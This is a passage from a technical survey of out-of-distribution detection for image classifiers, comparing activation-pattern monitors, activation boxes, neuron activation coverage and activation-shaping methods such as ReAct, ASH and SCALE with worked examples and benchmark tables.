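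| Classifier | γ | Validation images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The MNIST network misclassifies 1.19% of validation images, so errors are far more common among the flagged images than among images in general. But the monitor also misses more errors when γ is higher. Multiplying the two percentages in each MNIST row and dividing by the 1.19% error rate shows that the monitor catches about 69% of the errors with γ = 0 and about 16% with γ = 2. All the images belong to known classes, so the experiment measures misclassification detection and is only indirect evidence for OOD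 detection.

Hamming distance takes only whole-number values, which limits the choice of thresholds. FPR95 requires a threshold that rejects 5% of ID images, but on MNIST this monitor can reject 7.66% or 2.01% and nothing in between.

### Unseen but valid codes

Cheng and colleagues stress that the monitor's warnings are always genuine, in the sense that a flagged code lies outside the stored set and its margin. However, a flagged image is not necessarily OOD. With γ = 0, the stop-sign monitor flagged about a third of the validation images, although they came from the same dataset as the training images.

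An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a class has 6,000 training images, and 20 of the monitored neurons are each active for a random half of them. Those neurons can form 2²⁰ codes, or about a million, all equally valid. The training images include at most 0.6% of these codes, so a detector with γ = 0 flags more than 99% of new images from the same class. If only 10 neurons vary this way, there are 1,024 valid codes, and the detector flags about 0.3% of new images.

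Raising γ helps because each stored code then admits more codes. With 20 varying neurons and γ = 2, a stored code admits 211 codes, and the share of valid images flagged by the detector falls to about 30%. Real neurons don't vary independently, so real classes have fewer valid codes than in this example. Still, monitoring more neurons requires more training images or a larger γ.

Both remedies also make the monitor accept more OOD images. Storing another code can shorten an input's distance to the nearest stored code but never lengthen it. Cheng and colleagues choose γ on labelled validation images, raising it until flagged images are fairly likely to be misclassified. This controls how often the monitor flags familiar images, but doesn't measure how many unfamiliar ones it accepts.

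### What the on-off threshold discards

Suppose a training image produces the activations (0.8, 1.2, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), which give the code 110100. An OOD image with activations ten times as large, (8, 12, 0, 5, 0, 0), has the same code, so its distance is zero and no choice of γ can flag it. Mahalanobis distance on the raw features could flag it easily if such large values are rare in training. MDS++ and nearest-neighbour distance would also miss it, since both normalise the features.

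The threshold also exaggerates tiny differences. If the sixth neuron's activation rises from 0 to 0.01, the code becomes 110101, at distance 1. A rise from 0 to 10 would produce the same distance.

Using more bits per neuron recovers some of this information. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), Cheng divides each neuron's output into four intervals and encodes them with two bits. However, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (2023) that Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. If the four intervals have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 in increasing order, moving from the second to the third changes two bits, while moving from the first to the third changes only one. Liu and colleagues' neuron activation coverage instead grades each neuron's state by how often training inputs produced it.

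### Boxes of activation ranges

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record ranges of neuron values instead of on-off codes. For each class, they find the lowest value l_i and highest value u_i that each neuron i in a layer takes on the correctly classified training images. These intervals [l_i, u_i] form a box in feature space. The detector accepts a new image only if its features lie inside a box of the predicted class.

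A box can detect the image that produces activations ten times larger, if at least one activation exceeds its training maximum. But it doesn't capture which neurons are active together. If the training images of a class have features (5, 0) and (0, 5), the box runs from 0 to 5 on both axes and also contains (5, 5). On-off codes would distinguish (5, 5) from the training images, because its code is 11 and theirs are 10 and 01. Like Pei and colleagues' red nose, (5, 5) combines two familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

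Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the feature vectors of each class into groups with the k-means algorithm and building a separate box around each group. For example, separate boxes around (5, 0) and (0, 5) would exclude (5, 5). They add groups until the fit stops improving by more than a set fraction.

To test the method, they trained networks on some classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and treated the remaining classes as OOD, so the unfamiliar images had the same style as the training images. On MNIST, they tried every combination of the last three hidden layers and required all the monitored layers to accept an image. Adding layers increased the number of warnings, most of them correct. When the network was trained on many classes, the last hidden layer was good enough by itself, but with few training classes no single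 layer matched the combination.

False alarms remained a problem where data were scarce. GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%. They also tried adding the known-class test images to the data that define the boxes, which eliminated false alarms and often barely changed detection. The lack of false alarms doesn't show that the boxes generalise, though, because a box always contains the points that define it.

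Requiring every neuron to stay within its range is stricter for larger layers. If each of 84 neurons independently leaves its range on 0.1% of ID images, the detector flags about 8% of those images. Allowing one violation per image would lower this to about 0.3%. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a method by Hashemi and others that tolerates violations in this way, with ranges based on each neuron's mean and standard deviation.

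Boxes need little memory because each stores only two numbers per neuron, regardless of the size of the training set. Henzinger and colleagues' implementation of the decision-diagram monitor ran out of memory (8 GB) on a layer of 84 neurons, which explains why Cheng and colleagues monitored only a quarter of such a layer. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues report 8 seconds to build boxes for four layers and 2 seconds to check 10,000 test images, compared with 48 and 17 seconds for decision diagrams on one layer. But the 8 seconds appear to exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds on average.

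More detailed shapes take more computing time. Octagons, which add limits on pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds on one layer and performed worse than boxes on four layers. *Outside the Box* suggests that monitoring more layers is a better use of computing time than describing one layer more precisely, at least on MNIST.

### Binary patterns from convolutional layers

The monitors of Cheng and Henzinger used activations from small, fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters across the whole image and produces one grid of activations, called a channel, per filter. A direct on-off code for 512 channels of 28 × 28 values would have 401,408 bits. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022; presented at CVPR 2023) reduces each channel to its maximum or mean, which leaves 512 values.

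They then set a percentile p. According to Olber and colleagues' conference slides, the method sets the smallest p% of the values to zero and the remaining positive values to one. With 512 channels and p = 90, the code marks roughly the 51 strongest channels. Whether a channel counts as active depends on the image's other activations, so multiplying all the activations by ten leaves the code unchanged.

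Olber and colleagues argue that on-off codes may be enough because an inactive ReLU neuron passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so a training image changes only the weights of the neurons it activates. The gradient claim is correct, but it doesn't show that activation size is irrelevant. According to the derivation in the *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023), the gradient for an active neuron's weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so activation sizes affect what the network learns.

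Olber and colleagues store all the codes in an array instead of building decision diagrams, and compare a new code with them on a graphics processor. An exclusive-or operation marks the bits that differ, and the number of marked bits is the Hamming distance. In the paper's formula, the search covers the codes of all training images, whereas the slides describe a search within the predicted class.

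The array grows with the training set, but each bit takes little space. The ImageNet features that fill about 10 gigabytes in the nearest-neighbour method would need only about 0.3 gigabytes as on-off codes. Olber and colleagues timed the method at 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 (a convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet) and 15 on ResNet-50, compared with 3 and 8 for energy and 217 and 86 for Mahalanobis distance. However, their tests didn't include ImageNet-1K, where each new code would be compared with many more stored codes.

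No layer worked best everywhere, so Olber and colleagues use validation outliers to choose the layers, the percentile p and the type of pooling. They combine three to nine layers, either by adding up scaled distances or by majority vote. Tuning on one type of outlier can hurt detection of another. In one layer of a VGG-16 trained on Fashion-MNIST, p = 30 gave 83% accuracy in separating the training data from MNIST but 67% for random noise. With p = 90, the accuracy was 64% for MNIST and 79% for noise.

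To account for this risk, they tune each detector on one OOD dataset and test it on another in their main evaluation, which covers 308 combinations that mix similar and clearly different datasets. The table gives average AUROCs for their best summed-distance setting on each network. ODIN, one of the rival methods, divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the input before computing the maximum softmax probability.

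| Training data | Network | Binary patterns | Mahalanobis | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | VGG-16 | 91.37% | 88.36% | 86.50% | 81.48% |
| All datasets | ResNet-50 | 85.67% | 84.59% | 85.61% | 82.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 83.59% | 88.72% | 91.52% | 86.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 83.55% | 84.85% | 92.31% | 89.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 77.20% | 68.16% | 78.41% | 74.48% |
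| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 66.14% | 65.37% | 75.97% | 65.55% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 92.89% | 84.34% | 74.94% | 49.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 83.28% | 81.75% | 83.16% | 70.90% |

Binary patterns have the best overall average on both networks, but on ResNet-50 they lead ODIN by only 0.06 percentage points. Their clear lead on VGG-16 comes largely from Tiny ImageNet, where energy performed almost exactly at chance, possibly because of a problem with that classifier or with the scoring. On CIFAR-10, binary patterns did worse than all three other methods on both networks, trailing ODIN by about 8 to 9 points.

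## Neuron activation coverage

Liu and colleagues replace the on-off code with one histogram per neuron. A neuron's state is its output weighted by its influence on the prediction, and the histogram counts how many training images put the neuron in each range of states. A new image scores higher when it puts neurons in states that were common among the training images. The detector, NAC-UE (neuron activation coverage for uncertainty estimation), needs training images but not their labels, and it leaves the classifier unchanged.

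### From output to state

Let a_i be the output of neuron i in some layer. To measure the neuron's influence, Liu and colleagues first compare the prediction p with a uniform vector u, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D = Σ_k (1/K) log[(1/K) / p_k].

D is zero when the classifier finds all classes equally likely, and it grows as some classes become very improbable. Substituting the softmax formula for p_k gives

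D = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − (1/K) Σ_k z_k − log K,

which is the energy score minus the average logit and a constant. The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit z_k is the softmax probability p_k, and the derivative of the second is −1/K, so

∂D/∂z_k = p_k − 1/K.

The gradient at the logits is therefore p − u. The chain rule carries it back to the neuron:

∂D/∂a_i = Σ_k (∂z_k/∂a_i)(p_k − 1/K).

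The last step multiplies this gradient by the neuron's output and squeezes the product into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

s_i = σ(a_i · ∂D/∂a_i), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−αx)).

The steepness α controls how quickly the sigmoid approaches 0 or 1, and s_i is the neuron's activation state.

Multiplying a neuron's output by the gradient of a logit is a standard way to estimate how much the neuron contributed to that logit. The factor p_k − 1/K weights each contribution by how far the predicted probability of class k is from uniform. The neuron's state therefore depends on the classifier's confidence even before the detector compares it with the training data.

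A network with two features and two classes shows the effect. Suppose α = 1 and the final layer is the identity, so the logits equal the features. The features (2, 1) give p = (0.731, 0.269) and p − u = (0.231, −0.231). Multiplying each feature by its entry in p − u gives 2 × 0.231 = 0.462 and 1 × (−0.231) = −0.231, which the sigmoid maps to states of about 0.61 and 0.44.

| Features | Prediction | Products | States |
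|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (0.500, 0.500) | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (2, 1) | (0.731, 0.269) | 0.462, −0.231 | 0.61, 0.44 |
| (2, 0) | (0.881, 0.119) | 0.762, 0 | 0.68, 0.50 |

The first neuron's output is 2 in every row, but its state rises from 0.50 to 0.68 as the classifier becomes more confident.

The table also shows that a state of 0.5 can mean either that the neuron is inactive or that the classifier's output favours no class. If a neuron is inactive on many training images, states around 0.5 are common for it, so an OOD image that barely activates the neuron looks familiar there. The method might therefore miss black and single-colour images, which Müller and Hein found to trigger only weak activations.

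### From states to a score

Let κ_i(s) be the probability density of neuron i's state over the training images. The coverage of a state s is

Φ_i(s) = min(κ_i(s), r) / r,

where r is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. To estimate the density, the detector divides the range of states into M bins. If O of n training images fall into a bin of width h, the density there is O/(nh). Setting r = O*/(nh) simplifies the coverage to

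Φ_i(s) = min(O/O*, 1),

so in practice the user chooses O*, the number of training images needed to fill a bin.

Suppose O* = 50, and the bins that contain the states 0.61 and 0.44 hold 120 and 10 training images. The coverages are then min(120/50, 1) = 1 and 10/50 = 0.2. NAC-UE averages the coverages of the N neurons in a layer and adds up the layer averages:

S_NAC = Σ_layers (1/N) Σ_i Φ_i(s_i).

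With one layer, the score of the example is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6.

The cap keeps a very common state from compensating for a rare one. If a second image falls in bins with counts of 240 and 0, its score is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, lower than the first image's. Without the cap, the first image would score (2.4 + 0.2)/2 = 1.3 and the second (4.8 + 0)/2 = 2.4, so the second would look more familiar even though one of its states never occurred in training.

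Each layer's average lies between 0 and 1, so a layer with 64 neurons can change the total as much as one with 512. Liu and colleagues count 512 neurons in the last stage of a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in that of a ResNet-50, one per channel. For the ViT-B/16 transformer, they use the attention layers of three late blocks and the features just before the final layer.

They also rank models by robustness, using coverage averaged over all possible states instead of the states of one image. On all four networks they tested, this ranking agreed with accuracy on unfamiliar image styles better than validation accuracy did.

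### How much of the gain comes from coverage

The state combines the neuron's output, the gradients of the logits and the confidence p − u. Liu and colleagues tested each component alone and in combination, using the last stage of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Every row in the table uses the coverage histogram.

| Ingredients of the state | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 45.70% | 89.42% |
| Gradient | 84.20% | 64.13% |
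| Confidence | 59.39% | 80.96% |
| Output and gradient | 43.43% | 88.90% |
| Gradient and confidence | 49.29% | 87.85% |
| Output and confidence | 44.71% | 89.47% |
| All three | 26.89% | 94.57% |

Coverage of raw outputs already separates most OOD images from ID images, and influence weighting cuts the FPR95 by another 19 points. Almost all of this improvement requires all three components. Combining output and gradient gives a lower FPR95 than using either alone, but the AUROC is half a point lower than with raw output. Liu and colleagues' claim that the combination does better than either alone is therefore true only of FPR95.

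The formula suggests why the ingredients need each other. For the features that enter the final layer, the gradient ∂z_k/∂a_i is the weight W_ki, which is the same for every image. Weights alone therefore say little about an input. But when the classifier is confident in class c, the product becomes approximately

a_i (W_ci − W̄_i),

where W̄_i is neuron i's average weight over all classes. This is the neuron's support for the predicted class, relative to its support for the average class. Leaving out the output, the weights or the confidence removes, respectively, how active the neuron is, which classes it supports or which class the network predicts.

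Since all the rows use coverage, the experiment shows what weighting adds to coverage but not what coverage adds to weighting. Algebra gives part of the answer. If the detector skipped the sigmoid and the histogram and simply added up the products in the last feature layer, it would get

Σ_i a_i · ∂D/∂a_i = Σ_k (p_k − 1/K)(z_k − b_k),

where b_k is the constant that the final layer adds to logit k. The right-hand side depends only on the logits. In this layer, the weighted products can add information beyond the logits only if the detector treats the neurons separately, as the histograms do.

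Liu and colleagues took the gradient from GradNorm, an earlier detector that uses the size of a gradient of the same divergence as its score and keeps no record of the training data. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, GradNorm's average AUROC on the far-OOD sets is 90.25%, about four points below that of NAC-UE with one stage. On CIFAR-10, it reaches 57.55%, compared with 93.21% for NAC-UE. GradNorm treats a larger gradient as a sign of a more familiar image, while NAC-UE's histograms record which values are common. The two detectors also differ in how they combine neurons and in how much tuning they need, so the gap doesn't measure the value of coverage alone.

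Influence weighting can also hide unfamiliar activity. The cat-dog classifier described earlier had a feature for metal surfaces, which the final layer gave zero weight. The product of the feature's value and its influence is therefore zero, and its state is 0.5, whether the value is 0 or 6. Coverage of the raw outputs would detect the unusual value. Real networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, but activity in neurons with little influence has little effect on their states.

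Evidence from regression suggests that coverage can work without the confidence factor. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to networks that predict numbers instead of class probabilities. It replaced the KL divergence with the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the average output on a calibration set. For a network with a single output, that distance is the absolute difference divided by a standard deviation, so its derivative changes only in sign. The state therefore still includes the neuron's output and influence, but not the degree of confidence.

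Franke and colleagues trained small networks on ten tabular datasets and created OOD data by shifting the inputs by about four standard deviations. They measured how strongly each uncertainty score correlated with whether an input was ID or OOD. Coverage had the highest correlation on six datasets, ahead of an ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with randomly disabled neurons. The test favoured coverage because the shift was large and the researchers tuned the coverage settings on outliers generated in the same way as the test data.

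Franke and colleagues also checked whether the scores could predict ordinary errors on ID data. Coverage had the weakest correlation with the squared error on seven of the ten datasets. They see this as an advantage, because the score responds to unfamiliar inputs and little else. It also means high coverage doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction.

### Layers and settings

A ResNet has four stages, each a group of convolutional layers. Liu and colleagues started with the last stage and added earlier ones. The table gives the average AUROC on the far-OOD sets.

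| Stages used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.21% | 58.37% | 94.57% |
| 3 and 4 | 94.35% | 85.25% | 95.05% |
| 2 to 4 | 94.46% | 86.94% | 95.23% |
| 1 to 4 | 94.60% | 86.98% | 95.29% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the last stage is nearly enough on its own. On CIFAR-100, it performs barely better than chance, and adding the third stage improves AUROC by 27 points. The experiment never leaves out the last stage, so it doesn't show whether that stage contributes anything on CIFAR-100.

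Low accuracy can't be the main reason for the failure on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues suggest that less accurate classifiers have less stable neurons, and they use this to explain some of NAC-UE's weaker results. But the CIFAR-100 network is slightly more accurate than the ImageNet network, and on ImageNet the last stage works well by itself.

Giving the stages different weights can improve detection. A random search on CIFAR-10 found weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 for stages 1 to 4, which raised the AUROC from 94.60% to 95.80%. Liu and colleagues conclude that deeper layers often deserve more weight because they represent more of the image's meaning. In this solution, though, the deepest stage gets the same weight as the shallowest, and stage 3 gets the largest.

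The other settings also affect the AUROC. The next table shows how it changes on CIFAR-10 when each setting is varied separately and only the last stage is used.

| Steepness α | AUROC | Full-coverage density r | AUROC | Number of bins M | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.48% | 0.1 | 91.51% | 10 | 91.80% |
| 10 | 92.11% | 0.5 | 92.79% | 50 | 93.21% |
| 100 | 93.21% | 1 | 93.21% | 100 | 93.09% |
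| 500 | 86.00% | 5 | 92.17% | 500 | 91.11% |
| 1,000 | 54.69% | 50 | 90.38% | 1,000 | 89.69% |

The sigmoid's steepness, α, matters most because it determines which differences the histogram can resolve. Suppose a neuron's product is 0.01 on one image and 0.02 on another, and the histogram has 50 equally wide bins. With α = 1, the states are 0.5025 and 0.505, which fall into the same bin. With α = 100, they are 0.73 and 0.88, seven or eight bins apart. With α = 1,000, both are almost exactly 1 and share a bin. If the sigmoid is too steep, the histogram records only the product's sign and loses the gradation that distinguishes coverage from an on-off code.

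The right steepness depends on the typical size of the products, so it doesn't transfer between networks or layers. For the last stage, the chosen value is 100 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on ImageNet. For the first two stages on CIFAR-10, it is only 0.001. The second stage uses 50 bins. If they were equally wide, a sigmoid this flat would put all products between 0 and 80 into one bin, and the stage might record little more than the products' signs. However, Liu and colleagues describe their bins as logarithmically scaled, which could make the record finer.

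At extreme values of the density r, the method reduces to one of two simpler ones. When r is very low, a single training image is enough to cover a bin, so the detector only checks whether training reached a state, much like the sections in Ma and colleagues' software tests. Accidental activations then count as much as common ones. When r is very high, the cap never takes effect and coverage is proportional to density. With 50 equally wide bins, a bin's density can't exceed 50, so the last row for r shows the result without a cap. The AUROC drops by nearly three points and the FPR95 rises from 23.50% to 36.70%. Liu and colleagues explain that without the cap, many similar training images can dominate the record.

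Each stage has its own α, M and O*, so a four-stage detector has twelve settings. Liu and colleagues choose them using ID validation images and validation outliers, so NAC-UE depends on example OOD images even though its histograms contain only ID data. For the first stage of the ResNet-50, O* is 5,000, but the histograms use only 1,000 training images. If each image adds one count per neuron, no bin can fill up and this stage's coverage can't exceed 0.2. In that case, O* mainly gives the first stage a small weight.

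### Training images and running time

The histograms need little data. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 training images for both ResNets, which is 2% of a CIFAR training set and less than 0.1% of ImageNet's, and 50,000 for the ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they also drew random subsets of different sizes, five times each, and found that 1% of the training images worked about as well as all of them.

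A small sample is enough because each histogram describes a single number. With 1,000 images and 50 bins, a bin holds 20 images on average, and errors in individual histograms partly cancel when the detector averages hundreds of neurons. With 1,000 bins, the average falls to one image per bin and the counts become very noisy, which fits the lower AUROC in the table.

The histograms also take up little space. If the detector uses one value per channel, the four stages of a ResNet-50 need about 670,000 counts with the chosen numbers of bins. These counts fit in less than 3 megabytes, a tiny fraction of what the nearest-neighbour method stores.

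The detector computes a gradient as well as a prediction at test time. For the features before the final layer, the gradient is Wᵀ(p − u), which takes a single matrix multiplication. Earlier stages require a backward pass through part of the network. Liu and colleagues measured the total time on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and one consumer graphics card.

| Detector | Preparation | Inference | AUROC |
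|---|---|---|---|
| NAC-UE, stage 4 | 5.4 s | 39.6 s | 94.57% |
| NAC-UE, stages 3 and 4 | 6.8 s | 46.1 s | 95.05% |
| NAC-UE, stages 2 to 4 | 7.8 s | 69.7 s | 95.23% |
| ViM | 1,087.8 s | 48.1 s | 92.68% |

Preparation is fast largely because NAC-UE processes few training images. Inference takes longer when gradients must be computed back to earlier layers. Adding the second stage to the last two increases inference time by 51% and improves performance by 0.18 points. The timings cover at most three stages, although the main results use four.

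For one stage, NAC-UE had a shorter inference time than GEN (39.6 versus 43.3 seconds), even though GEN uses only the softmax probabilities and NAC-UE also computes a gradient and looks up 2,048 histograms. The difference probably reflects the implementations or the measurement, so the comparison may not be fair.

### Familiar states in unfamiliar combinations

NAC-UE treats neurons separately, so it needs little computation but can miss unusual combinations of activations that are each common on their own. Suppose two neurons are always both low or both high in training, with 500 images for each case. Each neuron's histogram then has 500 images in its low bin and 500 in its high bin. With O* = 50, all four bins have a coverage of 1. An image that puts the first neuron in its low bin and the second in its high bin therefore gets the highest possible score, although no training image produced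 this combination.

This limit follows from the formula, so it holds for any numbers. Shuffling each neuron's recorded states separately among the training images creates artificial inputs that mix states from many images, but it leaves each neuron's histogram unchanged. Because the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one neuron, the artificial inputs have the same average score as the real training images. Their scores may be spread differently around that average.

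Influence weighting restores some information about combinations of features, because the prediction p depends on all of them. In the first table of states, for example, the first neuron's state changed when only the second feature did. But this information reaches the detector only through the K class probabilities. An unusual combination can still go undetected if it leads to an ordinary prediction and puts each neuron in a common state, as Pei and colleagues' red nose might.

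Several detectors take combinations of activations into account. In the example with two neurons, the training images have the codes 00 and 11, so the code 01 is at a Hamming distance of 1 from both. Mahalanobis distance also separates the new combination clearly. If the low and high pairs form two classes with means (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, the point (0, 1) has a squared distance of 1/0.01 = 100 from the nearest mean, compared with an average of 2 for training images. Clustered boxes would exclude it too. The layer-wise measure in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* also accounts for interactions between neurons in a layer, but it is meant for assessing test sets.

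Recording combinations of neurons in histograms would take much more memory and training data. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and with 50 bins per neuron, each pair needs a histogram of 2,500 cells. With 1,000 training images, a cell would hold 0.4 images on average, so most valid combinations would not appear in any training image. Larger groups of neurons would leave even more valid combinations unseen, as happens with activation codes.

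Modelling neurons jointly also doesn't guarantee better detection. One of the detectors in Liu and colleagues' comparison uses Gram matrices, which record products of pairs of activations. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, its average AUROC is 71.73%, compared with 94.60% for NAC-UE. Apparently, many of the OOD images in these sets put enough individual neurons in unusual states for NAC-UE to detect them without modelling combinations. Ignoring combinations is likely to matter more for images that consist of familiar parts.

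### Strong responses inside a channel

Many networks average each convolutional channel into a single value before the final layer, a step called global pooling. This removes the pattern of activations inside each channel before a detector compares neurons. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use that pattern by reading the activations before pooling.

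Their method rests on the observation that an ID image tends to produce a few very strong activations in a channel, where the feature that the channel detects appears. An OOD image more often produces weak activity spread over many positions. Wan and colleagues compare each channel's maximum with its mean:

S_NAP = (1/C) Σ_j [max_j / (mean_j + ε)]²,

where C is the number of channels and ε = 1 keeps the denominator away from zero. Suppose a channel has four positions. The activations (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have a mean of 2, so average pooling makes them identical. The first contributes (8/3)² = 7.1 to the sum and the second only (2/3)² = 0.4.

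Unlike NAC-UE, this score uses no training images. It relies on a fixed assumption that familiar images produce strong, concentrated responses. The score depends heavily on this assumption, as adding earlier layers shows. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the score from the last layer before global pooling reached an AUROC of 92.45%. Multiplying it by the scores from three earlier points in the network reduced the AUROC to 58.99%. Wan and colleagues explain that early layers respond to edges and textures, which ID and OOD images share. NAC-UE, by contrast, improved when earlier layers were added on the ResNets it was tested on, perhaps because its histograms can adapt to the states typical of each layer. The way the scores are combined may also matter, since one poor score can distort a product more than a sum.

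Wan and colleagues mainly intend their score as a supplement to others. They combine it with the energy score through a weighted geometric mean,

S = S_energy^w · S_NAP^(1−w),

which requires a positive energy score. To choose w, they use ID images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions as stand-ins for OOD data. This avoids the need for validation outliers, but it tunes the score on covariate shift instead of new classes.

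The table shows the average AUROC for three types of network on ImageNet.

| Network | Energy | Neural Activation Prior | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 88.17% | 93.46% | 95.00% |
| DenseNet | 87.66% | 88.40% | 91.68% |
| ResNet | 87.05% | 82.76% | 92.02% |

Combining the new score with energy works best on all three networks. On the ResNet, the combination is five points better than energy alone, even though the new score alone is worse than energy. This suggests that the two scores are wrong on different inputs.

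The results for individual datasets fit the proposed mechanism. On MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, adding the new score to energy reduced the FPR95 from 58.05% to 11.74% on Textures, where a repeating pattern may cause weak activity across the whole image. On Places, a dataset of scene images, the FPR95 fell less, from 69.37% to 55.17%. Scenes often contain recognisable objects, which may trigger the strong local responses that the method associates with ID images.

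The idea applies less directly to transformers, which don't have the same kind of channels. A ViT-B/16 makes its prediction from a classification token, and Wan and colleagues use that token's attention weights over the parts of the image instead. These weights have a fixed mean, so the score is their maximum. It raised the average AUROC of energy on ImageNet from 74.31% to 79.58%.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when OOD images contain the same features as the training classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, adding their score raised the energy score's AUROC only from 89.76% to 90.69%.

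## Clipping, pruning and rescaling activations

Activation shaping edits the penultimate features a to give f(a), computes new logits z′ = W f(a) + b and scores the input from those logits, usually by energy. Unlike coverage detectors, it does not compare the input's neuron states with a record of the training data.

Two feature vectors with the same sum show what each choice of f does: a peaked one, (5, 2, 1, 0), and a more even one, (2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4). If the final layer has two classes and no biases, and weights every feature by 1 for one class and 0 for the other, both vectors have logits (8, 0) and an energy score of 8.0. Their difference lies in the null space of W, so no score computed from the original logits can separate them. Shaping can separate them because it treats large and small activations differently before the final layer adds them up.

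### Clipping large activations: ReAct

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, plotted the average activation of each penultimate neuron in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, the averages were nearly the same for all neurons. On OOD images they varied widely, and some neurons had very high values. ReAct limits these values, which can cause overconfident predictions, with a cap c:

f(a)_i = min(a_i, c).

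With c = 2.5, the peaked vector becomes (2.5, 2, 1, 0) and its energy score falls from 8.0 to 5.5. The even vector becomes (2.5, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4), with a score of 7.9.

ReAct sets the cap at a percentile of the activations on ID data, so it needs only one number from them. The table shows how the choice of percentile affects the ResNet-50. The detection figures are averages over iNaturalist, Textures and the scene datasets SUN and Places.

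| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy with clipped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | – | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |

The best cap also lowers a tenth of the in-distribution activations, so ReAct does more than remove abnormal spikes. If the cap is much lower, it erases differences that the classifier needs, and detection is worse than with the energy score alone. Sun, Guo and Li chose the cap's percentile using images of Gaussian noise, so they did not need real outliers for validation.

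They explain the gain by comparing how much the cap removes from each group. If an activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ before the ReLU, clipping reduces its average by

σφ(t) − (c − μ)[1 − Φ(t)], where t = (c − μ)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the reduction is 0.04 for σ = 0.5 and 0.20 for σ = 1. Doubling the spread therefore makes the loss almost five times as large. A long upper tail increases it further. Since OOD activations have both properties, clipping takes more from them.

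To extend the argument from activations to logits, Sun, Guo and Li assume that the weights of each class have a positive sum. They note that adding a large enough constant to every weight ensures this without changing the class probabilities. But adding t to every weight also adds t Σ_i a_i to every logit, which changes the energy score, so the assumption is a real restriction for energy. They don't impose it in their experiments, and they report that adding the constant improves detection.

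Sun, Guo and Li suspect that some of the high activations come from batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using its mean and variance over the training data. These statistics may not suit OOD images. When they used statistics from a batch of OOD images instead, the activations looked regular, and energy's AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. This method can't be used as a detector because it requires knowing which images are OOD. Batch normalisation also can't be the only cause, since networks with two other types of normalisation had irregular activations on OOD images too, and clipping helped on both.

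### Pruning and rescaling: ASH and SCALE

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, a method that removes small activations instead of limiting large ones. ASH sets every activation below the pth percentile of the same image's features to zero, so it needs no training data. Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that large networks represent each image in more detail than the task requires, and that deleting most of this detail cleans up the representation.

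ASH has three versions, which differ in what they do with the n activations that remain. Let Q be the sum of all the activations before pruning and Q_p the sum of those above the threshold. ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged. ASH-B replaces each of them with Q/n, so they are all equal and add up to the original total. ASH-S multiplies each of them by exp(r), where

r = Q / Q_p.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, keep this factor but drop the pruning. Their method, SCALE, uses the percentile only to compute r and then multiplies every feature by the same amount:

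f(a) = exp(r) · a.

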